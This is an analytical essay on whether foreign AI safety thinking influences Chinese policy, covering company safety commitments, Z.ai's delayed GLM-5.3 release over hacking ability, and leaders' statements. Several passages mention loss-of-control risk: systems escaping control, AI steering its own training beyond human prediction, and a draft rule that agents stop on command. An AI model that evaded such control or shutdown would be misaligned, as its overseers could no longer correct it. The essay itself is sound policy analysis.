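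CAICT's own statements are better evidence because they name foreign practice as a source. Its report on managing AI risks, *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), came out in the same month as the commitments. It says it draws widely on international experience, though it begins with a governance initiative that Xi announced in October 2023. CAICT then asked the signatories to describe, by 15 March 2025, how they were carrying out their commitments. Concordia AI reports that the request referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks.

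### Why the thresholds disappeared

Company interest probably explains the omissions better than it explains the borrowing. The AIIA needed companies to sign voluntarily, and appointing a safety team is a much easier promise to make than withholding a model, because not releasing a model could make a company lose its place in the market. Singer adds that red lines might have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it supported AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

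Some of the other omissions matter less. The Seoul commitments called for ways to tell whether pictures and sound came from AI, but China's deepfake rules already required labels. Chinese providers of public chatbots also had to give the regulator test results when they registered, so they had less need to promise to keep the government informed. The clause on open-source models reflects a local interest, since Chinese companies are especially strong in them.

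Domestic practice explains why the AIIA's commitments took the form of a voluntary pledge. The AIIA had already written one on online content in 2019, well before any foreign AI summit, so it didn't need the Seoul summit as a model.

There is also evidence that the AIIA and CAICT wanted recognition abroad. The commitments' English preamble calls such promises key to earning the trust of the "global community". In the updated version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), the English preamble refers to the trust of the "international community", while the parallel Chinese preamble refers only to society's trust. China Daily later noted that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had mentioned the 17 companies' commitments.

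Singer saw a wider pattern: China issues a domestic version of an idea, in the party's language, before joining the international one. For example, Xi's governance initiative came out two weeks before China signed the Bletchley declaration. Singer therefore hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris. Two companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, did, but DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business still hadn't by November 2025. For most of the 17 companies, the domestic text has so far been a substitute for the Seoul commitments.

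### What the signatories have done

The companies' answers to CAICT produced 43 rather generic examples of good practice. The July 2025 revision dropped the references to agents and robots, along with a promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" in them, so the commitments no longer clearly cover a system that escapes control.

Accounts differ on whether any Chinese company has met the Seoul commitments. AI Frontiers wrote in late 2025 that none had. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a table from an American non-profit, says that Z.ai had published a safety framework and was implementing it. Both can be right, since a company that is still implementing its framework hasn't yet met its commitments. The institute described OpenAI's progress in the same way, so Z.ai was not unusually slow.

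Z.ai has since gone further than publishing a document by delaying a release. In August 2026, it announced that it would hold back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Z.ai worked with vetted security partners. It contrasts this temporary delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

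A two-week delay is modest, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public. But the Seoul commitments were meant to encourage this kind of decision, and the company that made it was the first in China to sign them. That doesn't prove the signature mattered. Moonshot, which is not among the known signatories of either text, was also curbing the hacking abilities of its Kimi models by October 2026, judging by a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Both companies may instead have been responding to more dangerous models or more nervous regulators.

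The same newsletter reported that month that ByteDance had a new safety department. ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine, had promised in 2024 to have a specialist team, but ByteDance may have created the department for other reasons, and *anquan*, the Chinese word for safety, covers several kinds of work. For example, in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), China Media Project asked chatbots from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The sample questions for testing Chinese models class that subject as "undermining national unity", so a company that trains its chatbot to avoid it can truthfully report that it has done safety work.

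Singer thought the commitments might foreshadow regulation, because the AIIA's work in 2019 and 2020 had led to rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The algorithm rules came about two years after the earlier pledge. Almost two years have passed since the new commitments of December 2024, and no binding rule is known to be based on them.

### How far up do foreign ideas go?

Foreign safety research reaches people who advise ministries. In early 2025, experts from Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national lab, quoted Geoffrey Hinton and a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in a commentary on TC260's first framework. They wrote it for a journal overseen by the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which is widely linked to the intelligence service. ChinAI notes that a CAICT report full of foreign research had co-authors from MIIT and the Ministry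 of Public Security. It describes Chinese policymakers as "very plugged into" global AI governance.

Tracing ideas from there to the leadership is much harder. The most authoritative early text is the July 2024 decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee. It called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" but didn't specify which risks. The phrase appeared alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. But a senior official in Jiangsu province interpreted it more broadly in *People's Daily*, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models under control.

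The timing of the decision, a month after Tegmark's panel at BAAI, is weak evidence that the panel influenced it. Officials normally spend months drafting a plenum decision, and a panel on setting up an institute is an unlikely source for a line about regulation. Policy also influences experts, who often take up a subject once leaders have approved it. In December 2024, a think tank close to the security services published an essay arguing that AI safety would be a key area of work for five years because the plenum had mentioned it.

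More official texts followed in 2025. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January that unrestrained international competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. In February, China added AI safety to the risks that its national emergency plan requires officials to monitor. Three days later, a Politburo study session on public security grouped AI with disasters, food safety and cybersecurity, and favoured prevention.

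The official account of the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response. In Paris two months earlier, CnAISDA had asked for early warning of catastrophic AI, using the same Chinese word, *yujing*. The shared word doesn't show that the idea reached the Politburo from Bletchley through Paris, because China's Emergency Response Law has had a chapter on monitoring and *yujing* since 2007, and another on emergency response. The Politburo's staff could have taken the whole phrase from ordinary disaster planning.

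Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed that session, said in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public statement by him on frontier safety. He may have told the Politburo the same thing in April, or felt free to raise it only after the leaders had.

Foreigners have sometimes met senior officials directly too. On the same visit to Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton met the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on the Politburo, and a vice minister of science. The official accounts don't record which risks they discussed, though Hinton's public speeches that week were mostly about loss of control.

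In July 2026, Xi mentioned loss of control as a risk of AI specifically in a speech at the World AI Conference. This was his first known mention of it, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS, writing for DigiChina. He had raised the same danger in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Arcesati says he may not mean what Western safety researchers mean, since the party also uses "control" to refer to politics, cybersecurity and a preference for Chinese technology.

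Xi also spoke of AI's "inherent and secondary" risks. Ten months earlier, TC260 had sorted risks into inherent, application and derivative ones in its second framework, and the word that DigiChina translates as "secondary" can also mean "derivative". This may be the best sign so far that technical experts' language has reached Xi, though those experts work for a committee that the CAC directs. It is weak evidence of foreign influence, because the categories are the committee's own.

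The change may have other causes. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told DigiChina that Chinese leaders had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind the frontier. As the models got closer, the leaders had more reason to worry and more to gain abroad from looking responsible. On this account, the leaders changed their minds because of China's own progress, and foreign experts at most supplied the terms they used.

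### Do experts sway China's leaders?

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in June 2025, Singer and colleagues suggested that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing how China's leaders think about catastrophic risks. Their main evidence was that official language had become increasingly specific that spring. They acknowledged that these experts hold a minority position in Chinese AI policy, and left open whether the group could turn its prestige into policy.

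Their own test was whether top leaders would take up frontier safety at the July 2025 World AI Conference and whether concrete commitments would follow. The results were weak. Concordia AI found that the published summary of Premier Li Qiang's speech closely resembled his speech from the year before, and the conference's commitments were voluntary. A few months later, AI Frontiers published an essay in which the same researchers described frontier safety as secondary to growth. Xi's 2026 speech would have met the first part of the test, but it came a year late.

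The newsletter Geopolitechs was more sceptical in September 2025. It said that academics and well-known commentators were still arguing intensely about AI governance while the government had become more cautious, and that many of these discussions seemed to have little influence on policy, but it gave no examples. It also predicted that the new World AI Cooperation Organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. That hasn't clearly happened, since CnAISDA was still hosting foreign officials in July 2026, after the new organisation's founding agreement.

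The two views are partly compatible because they concern different groups. Geopolitechs describes a large number of scholars, many of whom want a general AI law. Carnegie describes a handful of people who have titles, former colleagues in office and invitations to advise. Leaders could ignore most academics and still listen to Xue or Yao. The remaining disagreement is over whether those few change what leaders do, or whether leaders call on them only when their advice is convenient.

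Past successes don't settle whether foreign safety ideas have changed Chinese policy. Scholars helped to loosen the generative AI rules in 2023, but the leadership already had economic reasons to want looser rules. Stronger evidence would be a case where safety experts ask for something that costs money or slows a popular product, and the government sides with them over companies' objections. Xue, Yao and others made such a request in 2024 when they called for more spending on safety, but no Chinese ministry is known to have acted on it.

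Testimony from the people who draft official texts would also help. Sheehan could trace the rule protecting delivery couriers to a magazine article because advisers on the drafting told him about it. Nobody has published comparable interviews about the Third Plenum decision or the April 2025 session. A dated memo with a leader's written comment would be even better evidence, but such memos rarely become public. Without either, a researcher can still check whether an idea appears in Chinese experts' work before it appears in official texts, and whether it is so specific that officials are unlikely to have thought of it themselves. A numerical threshold for self-replication copied from a published test would be specific enough, but "early warning" is not.

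The mandatory standard on AI agents that China is now drafting may provide the next real evidence. If it requires developers to prove that an agent stops on command, despite objections from companies that want to sell agents quickly, Carnegie's view will look much stronger. TC260 dropped its passage on long-term risks when it turned its generative AI tests into a national standard. If the agent standard also leaves loss of control to voluntary guidance, Geopolitechs's view will be more convincing, regardless of what Xi says in Shanghai.
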